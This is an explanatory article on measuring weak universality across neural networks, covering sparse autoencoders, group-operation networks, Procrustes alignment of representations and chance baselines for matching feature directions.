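# Measuring weak universality between neural network features: direction, function and meaning

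## What weak universality claims and what has to be measured

Weak universality is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks trained on similar tasks come to rely on the same underlying principles and develop similar features, though the details differ from network to network. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. If networks resemble each other inside, an explanation that took months to find for one model saves work on the next, so researchers don't have to start again with every model.

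### Features, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there is that neuron's activation. The whole list is a vector, and a direction in the space of such vectors is a weighted combination of neurons.

A feature is a unit of this internal representation that responds to some pattern in the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, treats features as directions; a single neuron is the simplest case. One of its examples is a family of curve detectors, which are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

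Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than anything that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Olah and colleagues traced the likely cause in a related circuit. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a dedicated car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can then distinguish them. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so a layer can carry more features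 than it has neurons. This makes the single neuron a poor unit for comparing two networks.

The usual tool for recovering the features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. For a vector $x$ from some layer, a standard SAE computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}} f(x).$$

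ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first equation is the encoder. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, which decides how strongly the feature responds to an input, and $f_i(x)$ is the resulting activation. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

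$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second pushes most activations to zero. (Decoder directions usually have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by scaling activations down and directions up.) The full set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary.

For an SAE, a feature is one learned direction together with its activations, and features can be compared by either. The SAE is itself a trained network with its own random starting point, size and penalty $\lambda$, so when the dictionaries of two models fail to match, the cause may be the SAEs rather than the models.

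### The universality hypothesis and its two versions

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed the best-known form of the hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". It is the third of the paper's three deliberately speculative claims. A circuit here is a set of features and the weights that connect them. As evidence, they pointed to curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same four networks contain high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. This helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects.

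They called this evidence anecdotal and explained why earlier evidence did not settle the matter. Previous work, including the unit matching of Yixuan Li and colleagues in 2015, had found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks. But a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would also be highly correlated on ordinary photographs, even though they are different features. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in many models.

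Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Findings from one network would therefore describe the next under strong universality, whereas under weak universality they would show researchers what kind of thing to look for, and the search would have to be repeated in each network.

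### Small networks that learn group operations

To tell the versions apart, Chughtai and colleagues needed a task whose possible features could be listed in advance using mathematics, so they chose group composition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called $S_5$, where the rule is to do one rearrangement after another. The network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ and must output their product $ab$. The main network has a lookup table for each input, one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and an output layer that computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer.

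The candidate features come from representation theory. A representation $\rho$ assigns a square matrix to each group element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices: $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which are the ones that do not break down into smaller ones. Apart from the trivial one, $S_5$ has six: "sign" (one-dimensional, with values plus or minus one), "standard" and "standard-sign" (both four-dimensional), two of dimension five, and one of dimension six.

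1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1}) = \rho(abc^{-1})$.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and $abc^{-1}$ is the identity exactly when $c = ab$, so the right answer gets the top score. These steps work with any irreducible representation, although some, such as the sign representation, do not distinguish all the elements, which produces ties. A network may also use several representations in parallel and add their scores.

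Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a special case that Nanda and others had already reverse-engineered. Each representation turns a number $a$ into a rotation by the angle $2\pi k a / p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. The score for candidate $c$ is then proportional to $\cos\big(2\pi k (a+b-c)/p\big)$. If $p$ is 7 and the inputs are 3 and 6, the correct answer is 2, and candidate 2 gets the highest possible score of 1 both in a network that uses frequency 1 and in one that uses frequency 2. The next-highest score, 0.62, goes to candidates 1 and 3 in the first network and to candidates 5 and 6 in the second. The first network stores $\cos(2\pi a/7)$ and the second stores $\cos(4\pi a/7)$, and the correlation between these over the seven possible inputs is zero. Anyone who matched features by their activations alone would conclude that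 the networks have nothing in common, although they run the same algorithm.

For $S_5$, Chughtai and colleagues checked the algorithm against one network in detail. The network's logits had a correlation of 0.51 with the scores predicted by the sign representation, 0.77 with those predicted by the standard representation, and zero with those predicted by the rest. The two sets of predicted scores together explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 logits. The lookup tables had rank 17 out of a possible 120, where rank is the number of independent directions in a table. Sign accounts for one of the 17 and the sixteen matrix entries of standard account for the others. Of the hidden neurons, 7 belonged to sign, 119 belonged to standard, and 2 never fired. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that carried $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation raised the network's loss from about two millionths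 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups with two architectures and four seeds (random starting points for training) each. The same family of circuits described every network, but different networks learned different members of the family. Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, with data and architecture held fixed, most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Networks consistently learned sign first, but they did not learn the others in strict order of dimension. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality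 and against strong universality.

### What later re-analyses changed

Later work has kept the weak claim but revised much of its basis, beginning with the algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. They found neurons organised by cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, all the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset. In a typical neuron, the contributions from the two inputs cancel to zero whenever the product lies in one particular coset. If the neuron fires, the product is not in that coset, and enough of these neurons together rule out every answer but one.

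Stander and colleagues found extensive evidence for this account. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, and over 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the neurons that did not show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. In a case central to the measurement problem, some networks built circuits on the cosets of the same ten-element subgroup, but the activity concentrated on one representation in some runs and on another in other runs. These are different circuits by the matrix account, but the coset account treats them as the same circuit, with identical behaviour.

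Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts are correct about single neurons but incomplete about how the neurons combine. They describe the matrices of a representation as shuffling a small set of vectors among themselves; for the standard representation of $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron with this structure is automatically both linked to a single representation and concentrated on cosets. They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that certifies a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input would. Across 100 networks on $S_5$, the program based on their own explanation certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45, while the one based on the coset explanation certified nothing for any. By this demanding standard, they claim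 to understand only about half of their networks. They also ran the coset study's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results came out in the same direction as in the original study. Passing such a test is therefore much weaker evidence for an explanation than failing it can be against one.

The word "arbitrary" has also needed qualifying. Networks learned standard far more often than standard-sign, which was puzzling because the two have the same dimension. Wu and colleagues noticed that the smallest set of vectors has 5 members for standard and 10 for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair, so it takes 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. How often networks learn each representation follows the size of this set rather than the representation's dimension.

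The order in which networks learn representations is also partly predictable. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with vanishingly small initial weights learn representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. With the simplest encoding, and for real-valued representations like those of $S_5$, the priority of a representation of dimension $n$ falls as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $k$ is the number of elements to combine. A four-dimensional representation has half the priority of a one-dimensional one when $k$ is 2, and a sixteenth when $k$ is 5. The smaller difference at $k = 2$ would explain why the ordering was hard to see in the original two-element task. The proof needs polynomial activation functions and several other simplifying assumptions, so it limits the claim that the order is arbitrary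 but doesn't refute it.

A theorem now supports the view that chance plays a role in which representation a network learns. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a two-layer network with squared activations settles, with probability one, on a single irreducible representation. In groups where the order of combination does not matter, such as modular addition, the neuron settles on the representation with the largest share of its random initial weights, and every nontrivial representation is equally likely to be the one.

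Whether two networks differ overall depends on how many of the available features each one learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures on this measure. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input line for each number learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies available for modulus $n$. Adding a trainable lookup table or a second hidden layer reduces this to a small number that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Two networks of the first kind trained from different seeds will learn the same frequencies, so strong universality holds at least for the list of frequencies. Seeds lead to different features when a network learns only a few of those it could have learned. This may well be true of language models, but nobody has a full list of the features they could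 learn to check this against.

Modular addition had also seemed to provide a counterexample to even the weak claim. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", in networks that differed only in their attention mechanism. In a Clock network the hidden layer receives a point on a circle at the summed angle of the two inputs, while in a Pizza network it receives the vector sum of two points on the circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined networks of both kinds, including the originals, but studied all the neurons of one frequency as a group instead of single neurons. In both kinds, the first-layer activity of such a group lay on the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. A third design, which keeps the two inputs apart, produced a torus in four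 dimensions, and the disc is a projection of that torus. These results remove the counterexample, but they rely on a looser idea of sameness, in which representations need only belong to a class of related shapes.

McCracken and colleagues had loosened the idea in another way, by relabeling a neuron's inputs. Multiplying the inputs by a suitable number modulo $n$ turns a neuron of almost any frequency into one of frequency 1. After this relabeling, neurons from different architectures look alike and fit a single abstract template. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to modular multiplication, where the elements do not form a group because some have no inverse.

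### From "analogous" to three questions

The group networks are probably the most favourable case interpretability researchers will get, because they know every possible input and every candidate feature. Even so, they disagreed for years about when two circuits are the same. Two neurons with frequencies 1 and 2 are unrelated if we compare activations, identical if we allow relabelling, and members of one family if we compare algorithms. The word "analogous" leaves unspecified which comparison to make, how close the agreement must be, and how much agreement unrelated features would show. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, asks more generally whether two models that predict identically must have internal variables that translate into one another. Existing theory gives conditions under which they must, but does not show that trained networks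 meet those conditions.

For features in real models, the loose word breaks up into three questions that have numerical answers.

- **Do the directions agree?** This compares the vectors themselves, usually by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.
- **Do the features do the same thing?** Full functional equivalence means that they respond to the same inputs and have the same effect on what the model computes next, within a stated error. Correlating activations tests the first half. The second half calls for ablation, which removes a feature's contribution from a layer and lets the rest of the model run.
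- **Do they mean the same thing?** A label is a short description in words of what a feature responds to, usually written by a language model. The test is whether a label that is accurate for a feature in one model stays accurate for its match in another.

Each answer also needs a chance baseline, the score that unrelated or randomly paired features would get under the same procedure. A correlation of 0.4 may be far above that baseline or no better than it.

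Two features can match in meaning and activations but differ in effect. In an invented example, two language models read the same 10,000 words, of which 2,000 are French. Feature A in the first model is active on all the French words and nothing else. Feature B in the second is active on 1,980 of them and nothing else. If each feature is either on or off, their correlation is 0.99, and the label "French text" is accurate for both. Removing A lowers the probability that the first model gives to the correct next French word from 0.30 to 0.05, and the model starts to switch to English. Removing B lowers the same probability in the second model only from 0.30 to 0.29, because other features there carry the information that later layers use. The two features' directions can't be compared yet, because the first coordinate of one model's vectors has no known relation to the first coordinate of the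 other's.

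## Putting two models into the same coordinates

The cosine between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. Using it to compare directions from two models assumes that the models' coordinates correspond, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. One model may record whether a text is French along its first axis, while another does so along its second. The cosine between the two "French" directions is then 0, even if both models use them in the same way.

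### Why the axes are arbitrary

Suppose a layer's vector is a row $h$, and a later layer computes a score $hw$ from it, where the column $w$ holds the later layer's weights. Replacing every $h$ with $hM$ and every $w$ with $M^{-1}w$, for an invertible matrix $M$, leaves the score unchanged because $(hM)(M^{-1}w) = hw$. The network still gives the same output on every input, although its internal vectors look different. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use this argument to distinguish properties of a network's function from properties of its coordinates. Pairings like $hw$, between a stored vector and a direction used to read it, belong to the function. Angles between stored vectors are preserved only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

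The freedom to change coordinates without changing a model's behaviour is greatest in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. ReLU neurons have less of this freedom because ReLU acts on each number separately. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that leave a small ReLU transformer's behaviour the same. These are reordering or rescaling its neurons and rotating its residual stream as a whole.

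How serious the problem is depends on what researchers compare. Two SAEs trained on one model share that model's coordinates, so researchers can compare their feature directions directly using cosine similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard for a layer of Pythia-160m (a small open language model), and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. So 42% agreement between SAEs trained on two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

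Two models with the same architecture but different random seeds have vectors with the same number of dimensions but unrelated axes. Mistakes are easiest to make in this case because the cosine formula still returns a number.

Two architectures usually also differ in width. Pythia-70m has 512 coordinates in its residual stream and Pythia-160m has 768, so the cosine between a vector from one and a vector from the other is undefined. Pairing the vectors also takes care, because models split text into tokens differently. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) compares vectors only at points in the text where a token ends in every model used to build the map. Murphy and Brostow kept only words that are a single token in all five model families they studied.

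### Orthogonal Procrustes

In the second and third cases, researchers first need an alignment map, a function fitted on shared inputs that converts one model's vectors to the other's coordinates. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best map that only rotates or reflects.

1. Run both models on the same $n$ inputs and record the vector at the chosen layer. Stack the first model's vectors as the rows of $X$ and the second model's as the rows of $Y$, so that row $i$ of each comes from the same input.
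2. Subtract the average row from each matrix, so that both sets of vectors are centred on zero.
3. Calculate $X^\top Y$, which records how each coordinate of the first model varies with each coordinate of the second.
4. Take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect) and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$.
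5. Set $R = UV^\top$.

This $R$ minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert$, the overall distance between the rotated first set and the second. To see why, expand the square:

$$\lVert XR - Y \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 + \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y).$$

A rotation preserves lengths, so the first two terms do not depend on $R$ and the task is to maximize the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top R^\top U$ is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^\top$. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which applies the method to different languages within one model, credits this closed form to Schönemann (1966).

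Here is an invented example in two dimensions. Both models read the words "chats", "chat", "cats" and "cat". The first model records language on its first axis and number on its second. The second model records language on its second axis and number, with the sign flipped, on its first:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 16 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

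The columns already average zero. The singular values are 16 and 4, and

$$R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The "French" direction is $(1, 0)$ in the first model and $(0, 1)$ in the second, so the two are 90° apart before alignment. Multiplying the first by $R$ gives $(0, 1)$, which reduces the angle to 0°. The fit used only the pairing of the words, not which direction means "French".

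The optimal $R$ is not always unique. If the inputs never vary along some direction, the data do not determine where $R$ should send it, so the computed $R$ is arbitrary there. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, the undetermined directions carried at most 1.7% of a new activation, and choosing a different optimal $R$ hardly changed the results. But a feature that lies mostly in such directions would get a meaningless cosine.

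The textbook method also requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions. Murphy and Brostow remove this requirement by keeping only as many singular vectors as the narrower space has dimensions. A map from 512 to 768 dimensions then preserves every angle but reaches only part of the wider space, while the map in the other direction discards at least 256 dimensions.

### Freer maps change the angles

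A rotation can fail to align two models because one stretches an axis that the other does not. Researchers can instead fit a general linear map, usually by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. An affine map adds a constant offset, which makes no difference once both sets of vectors are centred. A small neural network can also fit nonlinear relationships.

This freedom affects the angle between features, which the map was supposed to make measurable, so the same two features can look almost identical or only loosely related. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the first axis threefold turns them into $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, which are about 18° apart, with a cosine of 0.95. Stretching the second axis threefold instead makes the angle about 72°, with a cosine of 0.32.

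Encoder directions change in the opposite way to decoder directions. If the first axis stretches threefold, the encoder weights on that axis must shrink threefold to give the same scores. The network still computes the same thing, but the encoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ become $(1/3, 0)$ and $(1/3, 1)$, which are about 72° apart, while the angle between the matching decoder directions shrinks to 18°.

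In general, for a linear map $W$, the cosine between $u$ and $v$ after mapping is

$$\frac{u\,G\,v^\top}{\sqrt{u\,G\,u^\top}\,\sqrt{v\,G\,v^\top}}, \qquad G = WW^\top.$$

The matrix $G$ defines an inner product, which determines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The ordinary cosine uses the identity matrix for $G$, but a network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that choice. Kim and colleagues in effect use a different $G$, because they whiten each model's activations before mapping them, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. The angle between two features depends on the inner product, so a study that reports an angle should state which inner product it used.

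Because reading and writing directions move in opposite ways, a feature also needs two transfer rules. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carry a writing direction, which changes the model, forward through the map from A to B. They carry a reading direction through the transpose of a separate map from B to A. With a rotation, the two rules coincide because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Across three models from different families, transferred reading directions kept 81–91% of the target's above-chance performance. Transferred writing directions kept less of their effect than reading directions did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

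*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to whole SAEs. Model stitching feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers through a fitted map, called the stitch. Chen and colleagues train two affine stitches together, one in each direction, with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other. To use a small model's SAE on a larger model, they map the larger model's vector down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. Because the added steps are affine, this is equivalent to using a new SAE on the larger model, with encoder directions transformed by the downward map and decoder directions by the upward map.

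The stitched models worked, but imperfectly. GPT-2 small has a next-token loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. The first part of small joined to the last part of medium had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the weaker model alone. For Gemma 2, joining the 2B model to the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either original model (2.52 and 2.36). The transferred SAEs did better than random but worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that directions from a 512-dimensional model can span at most 512 of another model's 768 dimensions, so the transferred SAE misses anything in the rest.

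A good fit supports a different claim for each kind of map:

| Map | What it can change | What a good fit on new inputs supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Orientation | Both models arrange the inputs in the same shape |
| General linear map | Orientation, angles and relative lengths | Weighted sums of the first model's coordinates predict the second's |
| Small neural network | Almost anything | The first model's vectors contain the information in the second's |

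If a rotation does almost as well as a freer map, the stronger claim holds and angles keep their meaning. There is some evidence for this. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues that Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds as accurately as a general linear map did. Murphy and Brostow tested language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, then rotated that direction into another model and added it to that model's activations. The rotation retained 92% of the steering effect that a linear map achieved.

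*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared maps between models each trained on a single language. Maps with more freedom than a rotation gave lower reconstruction error but were worse at retrieving the matching sentence. A map can therefore move vectors closer to their targets on average while distorting the angles that distinguish sentences, so low reconstruction error alone is not a reason to prefer it.

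### Testing the map on new inputs

Any of these maps can fit noise. With 512 coordinates and 512 linearly independent inputs, a linear map can match the inputs to any targets, even shuffled ones. A rotation has 130,816 free parameters instead of the linear map's 262,144, so the risk is lower but still substantial. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can carry one such set almost exactly onto another. Fifty random directions in 512 dimensions, paired arbitrarily with fifty others, would reach an average cosine above 0.95 after a Procrustes fit.

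The remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others. Near-duplicates have to be on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotations between language models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stem with the first set. They also fitted a rotation to shuffled pairs as a chance baseline.

Held-out tests also show that some models don't align. Before building their shared system, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often a mapped vector's nearest neighbour among 4,096 new texts was the correct match. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the ones they rejected scored at most 5%. Their later successes involve only models that passed this screen, so they don't show how common such compatibility is.

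### Coordinates relative to shared anchors

Researchers can also avoid fitting a map by describing each vector through its relation to a set of shared inputs, called anchors. For anchors with vectors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in a given model, the relative coordinates of a direction $u$ are

$$\big(\cos(u, a_1), \dots, \cos(u, a_k)\big).$$

With "chats" and "cats" as anchors in the cat example, the first model's "French" direction has cosines of 0.89 and −0.89 with that model's vectors for these words. The second model's "French" direction has exactly the same cosines with the second model's vectors, although the raw angle between the two directions is 90°. These lists of cosines can be compared across architectures because each has $k$ entries, whatever the model's width.

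Kim and colleagues trace relative coordinates to work by Moschella and colleagues in 2023. The method doesn't fit a map, so there is none to overfit. But it makes the same assumption as Procrustes, because relative coordinates stay the same under rotation and equal scaling but change when one axis is stretched. They also lose information when there are fewer anchors than dimensions, and anchors that resemble one another add little information. Alternatively, training one dictionary on several models at once makes a separate alignment step unnecessary.

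### McCann's rotation study

McCann tested the rotation account directly on SAEs. The main models were nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, with no shared weights. McCann trained an SAE on one copy's residual stream, applied it unchanged to another's, and measured explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared reconstruction error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}.$$

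A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average vector every time scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the target but is uncorrelated with it scores −1, because the error's variance is the sum of the two variances.

When the SAEs were applied directly to the second copy's activations, their average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer's output onward. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two copies' activations, used it to move the second copy's into the first copy's coordinates, and applied the same SAEs. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The pattern was the same in a two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, with scores of 0.965–0.987 after rotation for fully independent seeds.

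Even a single model's coordinates change during training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, direct transfer scored −0.86 and transfer after rotation scored 0.73, though this is only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

The failure without a rotation is convincing, and is what we would expect if the axes are arbitrary. The recovery with a rotation is weaker evidence about features than it appears from the scores. On the bracket model, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94–0.98. An SAE can therefore score highly on vectors that contain none of the model's features, as long as they vary by the same amounts in the same directions as the real activations. A rotation that only lined up those directions could produce most of the recovery.

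The results were weaker for individual features. McCann ran one copy's SAE on both copies' Pythia activations and correlated each feature's responses between the two. The average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. McCann also does not describe testing the rotation on held-out inputs, although this probably matters less for the bracket model, because its batch of 1,024 sequences was large for a 64-dimensional space.

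McCann also claims that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32.00$ from the identity matrix, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no difference between the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations and those of random ones ($p = 1.000$). This p-value is weaker evidence than it looks because the test assumes independent draws, whereas the eigenvalues of a rotation repel one another and spread out unusually evenly. Where activations barely vary, $R$ is also determined by very little data and could look random for that reason alone. McCann asks for particular scrutiny of this claim in a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

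### Decoder cosines that are too high

One result in the study is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, a feature's best match had an average cosine of 0.91–0.93, and at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5.

If the second copy's activations are a rotated version of the first's, the directions needed to rebuild them should be rotated too. Under the fitted rotations, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is 0.0006. The raw comparison should therefore give results like those for unrelated directions, where the best match among 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16.

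McCann says that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. This explanation describes the conflict but doesn't resolve it, because a decoder has to write in the same coordinates as the activations it reconstructs.

If every SAE began with the same random weights and training moved the decoder directions only a little, the directions would still be similar after training, which would explain the high cosines. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show in *Ablating Archetypes* how large this effect can be for SAEs trained on one model. On activations from an image model, the average matched cosine was 0.57 for SAEs with different random starts and 0.93 for SAEs that started from the same dictionary, built from cluster centres in the data. On Pythia-160m, the figures were 0.80 and 0.89.

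Shared initialisations occur in practice. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection used the same initialisation seed. McCann's Pythia SAEs also had little training data to move them away from their initialisation. They were trained on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 in total, whereas Brzozowski and Chung used 50 million tokens to track how SAEs converge. Repeated passes over this small dataset could still have moved the directions a long way.

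McCann states in neither the paper nor the post whether the SAEs shared an initialisation, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

Brzozowski and Chung identify another source of inflated cosines. Activations often have a large average vector, and directions that all point partly towards it have high cosines with each other. Subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres on Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. But this effect should not make directions from two differently rotated models agree, because a random rotation would also turn the average vector.

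A decisive test would be to train the SAEs from different seeds and calculate the decoder cosines before and after applying $R$. If the rotation account is right, the raw cosines should drop to about 0.16 and the rotated ones should be much higher. If the rotated cosines were also low, the SAEs would be finding different directions in the two copies, no matter how well a rotation restored the reconstruction.

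## How close two directions must be: choosing an angular tolerance

Even in shared coordinates, two learned directions almost never coincide exactly. A study therefore has to choose an angular tolerance, the lowest cosine $\tau$ at which two directions $u$ and $v$ still count as the same feature:

$$\cos(u, v) \ge \tau.$$

Studies of SAEs often set $\tau$ to 0.7, which allows an angle of almost 46° between two directions, about halfway to perpendicular.

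| Lowest cosine | Largest angle | Squared length in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% |
| 0.96 | 16° | 92% |

The last column is the squared cosine, which is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ exactly at the 0.7 limit, $v = 0.70\,u + 0.71\,w$, where $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. The second feature, $v$, therefore points slightly more along $w$ than along the first feature, $u$.

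### What chance alone would produce

Whether 0.7 is strict or lenient depends on the typical cosine between unrelated directions. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Rotating the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis leaves the angle between them unchanged, and their cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of $v$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and $v$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages $1/d$. By symmetry, the cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036.

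A matching procedure picks the best of many candidates, which raises the score. In high dimensions the cosine follows a nearly normal distribution, so the probability that one random candidate exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is $F e^{-dt^2/2}$, which falls to one when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For $d = 768$ and a dictionary of $F = 16{,}384$ features, the formula gives a cosine of 0.16. This slightly overestimates the typical best match, which is nearer 0.14, because the formula omits a factor that makes large cosines rarer. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of such angles, including the smallest and largest.

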